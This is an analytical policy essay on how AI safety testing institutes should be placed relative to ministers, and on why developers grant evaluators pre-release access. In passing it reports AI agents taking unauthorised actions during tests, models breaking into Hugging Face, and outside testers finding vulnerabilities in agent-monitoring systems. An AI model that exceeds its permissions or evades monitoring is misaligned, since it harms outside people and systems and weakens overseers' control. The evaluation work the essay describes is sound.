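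Arm's-length bodies that only give advice seem especially likely to be abolished or merged. In 2010 the new British coalition government announced that it would abolish or merge a large number of public bodies, and O'Leary (2015) found that the government was five times more likely to choose advisory bodies than other types. Political turnover again had no significant effect. The Institute for Government's *Why abolishing public bodies often goes wrong* reports that the number of arm's-length bodies has fallen by more than half since 2010. Moving the UK institute out of its department without giving it powers could put it among the bodies that ministers find easiest to cut.

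Parliament can make it slower to abolish an institute. The 2022 act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for example, prevents ministers from using their power to dissolve the agency until ten years have passed. A future Parliament could repeal that protection, but it would have to do so openly, by passing a law.

The evidence on bodies closer to ministers is less reassuring. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies have their own managers and carry out a department's work, so they resemble the UK institute's present form more than arm's-length bodies do. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the agencies attracted media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, and the agencies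 that replaced closed ones performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

These results need not contradict the finding that political change did not matter, because the two studies looked at different bodies and different kinds of change. Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies, and they measured how far apart governments were on a left-right scale, not whether a new minister had arrived. Ministers change much more often than governments do. The most natural reading is that distance from ministers protects a body, at least from a new minister's wish to make a mark. But neither study compared the two types of body directly, so this is an inference, and the size of any protection is uncertain.

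Definitions also affect the results. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ceased to exist if its former staff carry on the same work in a new legal entity, and argues that such questions are the main difficulty in the debate. Lewis ignored changes of name. Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers and replacements as closures because a public body's reputation belongs to a particular, named organisation.

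None of these studies measures reprioritisation, which is probably the more common danger for an AI institute. An agency can also survive but lose responsibilities, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. The Labour government created it in 2000, after a decade of food scares had destroyed much of the public's trust in ministers' assurances. Press reports suggested in 2010 that a new government was thinking of abolishing it. The agency survived, so a survival study would count it as a success, but ministers took back its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what it is sold as. When suppliers passed off horse meat as beef a few years later, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

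### What the legal proposals would change

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed both parts of the remedy in November 2024. He told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body. Neither change has happened. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, and nothing obliged later ministers to keep his promise. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

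The debate over statutory testing resumed in the summer of 2026. On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that he still defended the voluntary system, because Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving the institute early access to their recent main models.

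Two incidents soon made that position harder to defend. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. A few days later the UK institute had its own incident, in which AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Some of these actions affected real people and systems outside the test, though the institute identified no harm.

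Members of Parliament used the first incident to question the voluntary system. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). But the incidents at the UK institute complicate the case for more power. If Parliament gave testers a right to demand the most capable models, it would also need to say how testers must contain those models.

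The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) ten days after Onwurah's letter. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that the committee's 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy. A regulator built for those purposes might never request access to an unreleased model to test whether it could help someone make a weapon.

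*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The second is the UK institute's lack of statutory powers for access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that under voluntary cooperation, nobody can guarantee that the institute will get early access, or that anything will be done when it and a company disagree about a model's safety. The list also includes the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's release. It does not include the institute's independence from ministers, so British legislators seem more worried about companies refusing to cooperate than about ministers redirecting the institute's work.

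The committee acknowledges that a British law on access would have limited reach, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might simply launch elsewhere first. Google did something similar in 2023, when it released its Bard chatbot in the European Union almost four months later than in Britain, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Such a law would also be difficult to draft because, as eWeek points out, it would have to specify whether a test covers only the underlying model or the full agent, with its tools, passwords and network connections.

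The main American proposal would make the US centre more permanent but would not change its access to laboratories. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's maximum funding for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

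An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still approve the money each year. The centre would also remain inside NIST, where the commerce secretary could keep setting its priorities. The measures that Roll Call describes concern money, hiring and another new name, and none requires a developer to supply a model. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis, set rules on frontier model safety and override many state AI laws. The override is likely to be contentious.

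The European Union already has the legal powers that the British committee finds missing. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model through a technical interface or other means, including access to its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for refusing to give access for an evaluation. The Act applies to American companies that supply their models in the European market.

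Even so, the Act does not clearly give access to models before deployment. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's right to evaluate a model is therefore most secure after release, when the developer has less time to fix a fault before it does harm. The Commission also needs a reason to evaluate a model, such as inadequate documentation or a suspected Europe-wide risk.

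The AI Office, which does this work, is an ordinary part of the Commission and has neither its own board nor a head with a protected term. The strongest legal powers in this field thus belong to a unit about as embedded as the UK institute. A government can create a legal right to examine models without moving its testers to arm's length.

| Proposal or law | Status | Right of access to models | Permanence |
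|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's plan of November 2024 | Never enacted | Yes, through binding agreements | Yes, if an act had created the new body |
| Statutory access in Britain | Under debate in 2026 | Yes | For the right, but not for the institute |
| House Science Committee bill | Approved in committee, June 2026 | No | Yes, but Congress would still vote the money each year |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, mainly after release | For the powers, but not for the AI Office |

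If the aim is access, legal power seems to me more useful than insulation from ministers, because testers now lack the developer's consent. A permanent institute without powers could wait decades for developers to offer access. But a developer that now volunteers more than the finished model, such as a version without safeguards, might respond to a legal duty by supplying only what the law lists.

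### Whom the testers answer to

Independence from ministers raises the question of who would hold the testers to account. Ministers now answer to Parliament for the UK institute, and members of Parliament have complained that the institute itself is hard to reach. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director on 7 September, committee chair Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had not confirmed the request until that week. The institute had then proposed a date when members would be away for the party conferences. Byrne wrote that public institutions were not expected to treat Parliament in this way.

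The delay is weak evidence that embedding makes the institute unaccountable. The request came in the month the government broke up the institute's parent department, and a new director took over in August. The delay was also resolved fairly quickly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that the institute gave evidence on 13 October, alongside senior officials and after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Still, a parliamentary committee had to ask publicly for a meeting with a body whose directors can write directly to the prime minister.

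An arm's-length institute could have a clearer duty to Parliament. An act could require the institute to publish an annual report and its chair to give evidence in person, and could let a committee question the candidate for chair. Congress could do much the same in the United States. None of these measures would require giving the institute power over developers, and some could also apply to a directorate.

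Critics reply that arm's-length bodies make it harder to know whom to blame. Diamond argues in *A bonfire of the quangos?* that such agencies have made lines of accountability increasingly confused. He discusses the British health secretary's decision to abolish NHS England, the arm's-length body that ran much of the health service. Politicians from several parties praised the decision. The Institute for Government is more cautious. It notes that ministers are "ultimately on the hook" for public bodies, but that abolishing those bodies does not necessarily make ministers more accountable. Ministers still need clear legislation, reporting lines and ways to measure performance.

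This disagreement is easier to settle for an institute that tests models than for one that decides whether companies may release them. Ministers can let experts report what a model does without giving up any decision voters expect them to make. How much risk society should accept is a political question, and *Guardrails for growth* says it must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. An institute could therefore have full control over its tests and publications while ministers kept any power to stop a release. The public could then see when ministers had ignored a warning.

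A body at arm's length from ministers can still have close ties to AI companies. In a letter of September 2026, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would protect commercially valuable information. ARIA has its own act and the ten-year protection from ministers, but neither prevented the problem. An AI institute at arm's length would need strict rules on outside jobs, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them or may want to later.

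### An independent body that nobody listens to

Supporters of embedding also reply that an institute outside ministers' control may have no minister to defend it. Somebody has to argue for its budget in the yearly spending round, and persuade the rest of government to act when it finds a dangerous fault. A technology secretary who regards the institute as a personal achievement will do both, but may have little interest in an independent board that publishes awkward findings.

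The Office of Technology Assessment is a warning from a similar field. The US Congress created it by law in 1972 to provide expert advice on science and technology. It belonged to the legislature, so presidents could not direct it, and its budget did not go through the White House. Lewis lists it among the agencies that closed in 1995, after Republicans had won control of Congress. The new majority stopped funding it without repealing the act that had created it. Despite its legal basis and its independence from the president, the office had too few powerful supporters in Congress, which controlled its funding.

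An independent body can also lose allies. The Food Standards Agency declined early on to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. It later argued for food labelling that retailers disliked, and labelling was among the responsibilities it lost in 2010. Greasley and Hanretty do not show that its position on labelling caused the loss, but an expert body that contradicts ministers and annoys an industry should expect attempts to narrow its work.

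I think this reply is right about the danger but overstates how far embedding removes it. A ministerial sponsor can lose an election, as Sunak did, or change jobs, as Kyle did. Research on British executive agencies suggests that the next minister may want to replace a predecessor's favourite project. Sponsorship by one politician is valuable while it lasts, and a young institute probably needs it more than an established one.

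People outside government who rely on the institute's work would be a more durable source of support. Lewis notes, drawing on Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, that politicians in parliamentary systems cannot count on law alone to protect their policies. They also organise the groups that benefit, so that changing the policies would hurt a later government politically. The UK institute has the beginnings of such a constituency. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, its free software for testing models. They suggest that the institute could also help set the standards that testing firms must meet before they work on critical infrastructure. Firms and public bodies that depended on those standards would have reason to object if ministers neglected the institute. Their support would not give the institute access to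 unreleased models, but it would make closing or redirecting the institute more noticeable.

### Weighing early access against lasting access

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what someone has to believe to prefer one design over the other. Suppose an embedded institute gets access worth 1 a year while the government is friendly to it. In each year after the first, if no unfriendly government has yet taken office, there is a chance q that one will. From then on, the institute's access is worth only r a year. An insulated institute gets access worth less than 1 a year, because no prime minister is asking on its behalf, but it gets the same amount every year.

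With q = 0.2 and r = 0.3, the embedded institute can expect 1 in the first year. In the second year there is an 80 per cent chance that it still gets 1 and a 20 per cent chance that it gets 0.3, which gives an average of 0.86. The average falls to about 0.75 in the third year and 0.39 in the tenth. The general formula for the ten-year total is:

10r + (1 − r) × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰] / q

The first term is the access that the embedded institute keeps whatever happens, and the second is the extra access it gets as long as its allies stay in power. The total is about 6.1, so an insulated institute does equally well if its access is worth 0.61 a year. If unfriendly changes are rarer, with q = 0.1, the embedded institute's total rises to about 7.6 and the insulated one needs 0.76 a year to match it.

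The period matters too. Over only three years, with q back at 0.2, the insulated institute would need about 0.87 a year. People who expect the most dangerous models very soon should therefore put more weight on what embedding can obtain now, while those who expect the danger to last for decades should care more about what remains after several changes of government.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of an unfriendly change is the same every year, which is probably wrong, partly because elections come at intervals. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close agencies only after learning about them. They found that, for American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk of closure does not simply fall with age. A new institute may be fairly safe at first and more exposed a few years later, once politicians have formed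 an opinion of it. An insulated institute would also face some risk of its own.

The result depends on three unknowns. One is how much access embedding adds, which in the example is the gap between 1 and whatever an insulated institute would get. Nobody has observed that gap. If developers would open their models to any competent tester, the gap is small and insulation is clearly the better choice.

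The case also depends on how often a change of minister or governing party is unfriendly to the institute. Studies of how long agencies survive give only a rough guide, since they measure closures and an institute can lose its access or its freedom to publish without closing. Changes of party are also a rough guide, because a new governing party may support the institute and a new minister from the same party may be unfriendly to it.

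The last unknown is how much access survives such a change. With q at 0.2, the insulated institute would need 0.78 a year to keep up if r were 0.6 instead of 0.3, but only 0.45 if no access survived. How much survives depends largely on the companies, which may keep sharing models with testers whom a new government has renamed or neglected, or may use the change as an excuse to stop.

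## The view that developers grant access for their own reasons

Developers will keep sharing models with an institute that its ministers have neglected if the benefits of testing outweigh the trouble. Some people think they usually do, and that this is why companies gave governments access to their models at all. On this view, Sunak's request may have determined when and where they did so, but the companies would have given access to any competent tester before long.

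### What a developer gains from outside testers

Outside testers find faults at little cost to the company. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, lists two examples from 2026 in its *Updates*. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that two people, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. The AI Security Institute made a similar case for its own tests, arguing that outsiders may give a developer "a fuller capability profile" of a model than the developer's own staff produce.

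A favourable report also means more when it comes from outside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Sam Altman gives a similar reason in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which quotes him as expecting outside opinions on safety work to become "increasingly important and valuable".

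Rivalry gives developers another reason to grant access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators access like that of its employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman then promised OpenAI would do the same. Once one leading company has made such an offer, competitors that don't match it have to explain why.

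The evidence for the other two motives, pleasing government customers and heading off regulation, is more circumstantial. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a company that wants such contracts has a reason to be on good terms with government testers. Britain's AI minister had used developers' cooperation to defend the voluntary system, so that cooperation had become an argument against a law, whether or not the companies intended it to.

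If these motives are enough by themselves, nonprofits should get about as good access as the institutes. Placing an institute inside a ministry should make little difference where developers see no use for its tests, and developers should keep granting access when a government drops a legal requirement. The record allows at least a rough check of each prediction.

### Evaluators with no minister behind them

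Private testing began before either institute existed. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, two months before Altman went to Downing Street. One of the testers was ARC Evals, the team that later became METR.

The companies were willing to give outsiders limited access before a prime minister asked, but on terms that committed them to very little. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies as informal pilots, without the formal access commitments that METR thought evaluators needed. It also quotes an assessment of GPT-4 acknowledging that the testers would have to examine the final version, and fine-tune it themselves, before anyone could reliably judge its risks.

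By early 2026 developers were sharing far more. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR wanted to assess the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, so it examined systems that the companies might not release for months, if ever.

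Anthropic went further that autumn, giving six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides which passages fall within them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples of these categories, and adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

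METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much those redactions can matter. METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

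METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work had started two months before that announcement, so older terms may explain the difference. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on evidence readers could not see.

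OpenAI offered less. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ from one organisation to the next:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will look at training and internal use as well as at test results. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
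- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

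Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about OpenAI's control. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Altman had promised in September to give the same access as an employee has, but Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to that, and NPR found many safety researchers disappointed for the same reason.

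Even so, these evaluators see parts of a company that the institutes' known agreements hardly cover. The UK institute's published requests mostly concern the model and the company's own tests of it. METR and Apollo also examine how a company trains, monitors and uses its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The institutes may have seen more than they have disclosed, and the US centre has tested models on a scale that these short pilots do not match. But the nonprofits have gained their access without ministerial backing.

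The nonprofits are in some ways better placed to publish. Their agreements give them a stated right to do so, whereas the UK institute relies on custom and the US centre has reportedly had to stop its public reports on leading models. A nonprofit can publish a finding that embarrasses the White House, but it faces pressure from the developer, which can remove the evidence for that finding.

Lack of money has not prevented nonprofits such as METR from getting access. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the US centre's annual budget, although the commitments may cover several years. A well-funded nonprofit can hire the same kind of specialist as a government institute, usually with fewer restrictions on pay.

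The claim that developers would admit *any* competent tester is harder to support, because the companies choose whom to admit. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is less independent than the law requires a financial auditor to be. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

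Both points are fair, though the second applies almost equally to the UK institute, which also has no legal right to a model. The first suggests that a better version of the claim is that developers admit competent testers whom they trust. A government institute is different because a company that wants to cooperate with Britain has only one British institute to work with. Ministers may therefore help most when companies would not have chosen the tester themselves. This is only a conjecture, since the institutes also recruited many people whom the companies already knew.

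### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that ministers elsewhere have tried to copy the British model, often with help from the UK institute. If being inside government were enough to gain access to laboratories, the institutes most embedded in government should also have early access to models.

France's institute is among the most embedded in government. France created it in January 2025 by joining existing public bodies, without making it a separate legal entity, and put it partly under the secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister. Canada placed its institute in the federal industry department in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Australia announced an institute in its own industry department a year later.

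Other institutes are further from ministers. Japan's, founded in February 2024, is in a public agency that the economy ministry supervises. South Korea's is part of a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and has had a basis in law since the country's AI law took effect in January 2026. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

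The clearest agreements with a leading American developer do not match how close each institute is to ministers. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation in October 2025 with Japan's institute, which is a step away from ministers, and another in the spring of 2026 with the Australian government, whose institute is inside a department. Anthropic says the memoranda cover evaluation methods, shared findings and joint tests. Neither is a public promise of access to every major model before release, which the US centre obtained from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

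There is little public sign that the Canadian, French, Singaporean or South Korean institutes have regular early access. This is only weak evidence that they lack it, because they may have private arrangements. The institutes' joint exercises are also consistent with a lack of early access, because they have mostly used models that anyone could download. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had released that July. Later exercises used models such as Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

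This counts against the idea that embedding is sufficient. It also fits poorly with the claim that developers welcome every competent tester, since Japan and Canada have good AI researchers. A narrower claim can explain the pattern: developers welcome testers who add enough to justify the work and risk of giving them access. Each additional tester takes up engineers' time and gives attackers another route to the company's secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses, although it believes they took nothing sensitive. A developer that already has reports from Britain, the United States and several nonprofits may gain little from a sixth or seventh set of biology questions. It would gain more from a tester who offered something new, such as attacks in Japanese or Korean.

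The UK institute's early start may also have mattered. It asked for access before any other government did, and later had the staff to make its tests useful. But the three companies made their original promise in May 2023, before the British team had any expertise to offer. This is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because any benefit the companies expected then must have come from the government behind the testers or from public approval.

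### A duty to report, and its repeal

The American record is one way to check whether the companies cooperated because of a legal duty. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report who held the model weights and how they protected them from theft.

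The duty was weaker than it sounds. No model was publicly known to have passed the general threshold when Biden signed the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring companies to report every quarter. METR commented in October, suggesting changes on security and red teaming. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

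OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US centre while the duty was in force, but they remained interested after its repeal, which suggests that the duty was not their main reason for signing. OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, three months after the repeal. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, OpenAI said that the American and British institutes had tested the model before its release, as had the private evaluators METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It said that third-party assessors had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch, but did not specify what each tester received. By May 2026 the US centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements and still had access to unreleased models.

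The agreements survived the end of the reporting duty, so that duty was probably not the reason developers kept to them. Their survival is much weaker evidence against the threat of law in general as a motive, because other rules were arriving as this one disappeared. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month later California passed a law that makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. A company that wanted Congress to override such state laws would have had a strong reason to keep working with the federal body that tests its models.

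The new administration could reward or punish companies by deciding whether to buy their products and by controlling the export of the chips they depend on. So the repeal removed one legal duty but left the companies with many reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government. Those reasons are "their own" in the sense that nobody forced the companies to sign, but they would not exist without a government. The motive of heading off regulation therefore fits both the first view and the third, which disagree only about whether the testers themselves have to work for a minister.

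| Evaluator | Tie to ministers | Legal power to demand a model | Pre-release access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Inside a government department | None | Yes, by voluntary agreement | By custom, and ministers could stop it |
| US centre | Inside the Commerce Department | None | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Public reports on leading models reportedly halted in June 2026 |
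| METR at Anthropic | None | None | Yes, close to that of the company's own risk staff | No company veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | None | None | Yes, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact, and Transluce may not report on internal-only models |
| Australia's institute | Inside the industry department | None known | Unclear; joint tests under an agreement with Anthropic | Unclear |
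| Japan's institute | Inside an agency supervised by the economy ministry | None known | Unclear; cooperation on methods with Anthropic | Has published methods and joint tests of released models |
| Canadian and French institutes | Inside government | None known | Little public sign of it | Have joined in tests of released models |
| Singaporean and South Korean institutes | In a university and a state-funded research institute | None known | Little public sign of it | Have joined in tests of released models |

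The table does not support the idea that a tie to ministers is either necessary or sufficient for access. It also does not show that the tie is useless, since the two institutes with the best-documented access are both embedded. Both also belong to governments that the companies had strong reasons to please.

### What private testers may owe to governments

Private evaluators cannot replace the institutes on every subject. A tester may need sensitive knowledge to judge whether a model would help someone attack a power station or make a nerve agent, and the UK institute's founding paper gave this as a reason for government testing. METR and Apollo mostly study other dangers, such as models that deceive their developers or evade monitoring, where the important secrets belong to the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, so the state is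 not the only source of expertise in weapons. But biologists without security clearance cannot use classified intelligence to design tests.

Developers might therefore admit nonprofits for one purpose and governments for another. If so, METR's deep access at Anthropic is weak evidence of how much access a British institute independent of ministers would have received for its biological weapons tests. A better comparison would be a public body that has security clearance but does not report to a minister, and neither country has created one for AI.

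The order of events also counts against the third view. In 2023 METR had only informal pilots. Four companies gave it their best internal models in early 2026. By then the companies had spent years making public promises about outside testing, at Bletchley Park and elsewhere, and had supplied models to two governments. Those dealings probably made it easier for a nonprofit to ask for access. Lawyers had already drafted access agreements, and security teams had seen that outsiders could handle an unreleased model without leaking it.

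Models also became much more capable over the same years, and that alone would have increased the demand for outside checks. In summer 2026, AI agents acted outside their instructions in a series of cases, and within weeks Amodei and Altman had both promised access for evaluators. Those incidents probably explain the timing of these latest offers better than anything the institutes did.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling that pledge, even though "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". Amodei and Altman had made their own promises more than two weeks before the signing, which suggests that the accord did not prompt those promises, though they may have known it was coming.

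The private evaluators have some ties to governments. METR belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the US centre, has a partnership with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Anthropic now wants governments to be more involved. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

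## Whether the promised access was delivered, 2023 to 2026

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, then the most capable language model available to the public, without giving the UK institute any time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Two years later Anthropic gave the institute a model that the company had decided not to release to the public.

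The UK institute stayed in the same department from November 2023 until July 2026, and the US centre has never left NIST, yet their access to models changed a good deal over those years. Their place in government therefore cannot explain the changes by itself. Political attention might explain them, because it rose and fell over the same period.

### The shortfall of spring 2024

In February 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a *Financial Times* report that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that nothing obliged the companies to change or delay a product. Hogarth answered on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to government testing before release, and that his institute was "putting that into practice".

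The government said that testing had already begun. According to a summary by techUK, a trade body for technology firms, the institute said in its progress report that month that it had started pre-deployment tests for companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The mention of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the release of Claude 3 a few weeks later, unless the institute had tested some other Anthropic system.

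On 19 April 2024, Politico reported that Sunak was struggling to put his testing deal into effect. According to the summary of the story in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, of its Gemini model, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to share any unreleased model. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. People at other laboratories worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow their releases.

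Two days before that story, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, had asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had seen the models that developers were about to release and whether developers had made the changes it requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but she would not name them because the information was commercially sensitive. On the second question, she said only that the government expected developers to act on any risks.

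The AI Security Institute came closest to replying on 20 May, in the progress report in which Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the companies. The institute disclosed that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had mentioned in the Budget, but it did not name the model. A single pre-deployment test in the six months after Bletchley is consistent with Politico's account, and if the model was Gemini, the two accounts agree completely.

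The committee was not satisfied, and on 28 May it asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested early, the changes that developers had made or refused to make, and any company that had denied the institute access. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the department did not answer its questions about access. Sunak had by then called an election, and it was the Labour government that replied to the committee, in January 2025. *Governance of AI*, a summary of the reply by the law firm Wiggin, says that work on securing access agreements was still going on.

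Whether the three companies broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. Sunak's announcement of June 2023 covered OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta had joined only the vaguer Bletchley statement. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter raised this doubt in the comments, and its editors rewrote the opening paragraph to set out the evidence more clearly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's list of companies that had promised early access included Microsoft but not Meta, and this disagreement over who had made the commitment made it hard for ministers to enforce.

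The episode casts some doubt on the view that a prime minister's backing secures access to laboratories. Sunak had asked for the access in person, and in April 2024 he was still in office and about to co-host a second summit with South Korea. Six months may have been too short to draft contracts and set up secure connections, and the companies' questions in February suggest that a lot was still unsettled, but Google DeepMind faced the same difficulties and still provided access. It was also the only one of the four with its headquarters in London, while Meta gave its American nationality as a reason for staying out. Sunak's backing may have mattered mostly to the company with the most at stake in Britain.

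### The first joint tests

Access had improved by the autumn. The AI Security Institute had reported one pre-deployment test in May, but its account of its first year mentioned "several". Sunak left office between the two reports, and on 29 August the US centre signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two institutes then worked together on the tests that produced their first detailed public results for unreleased models.

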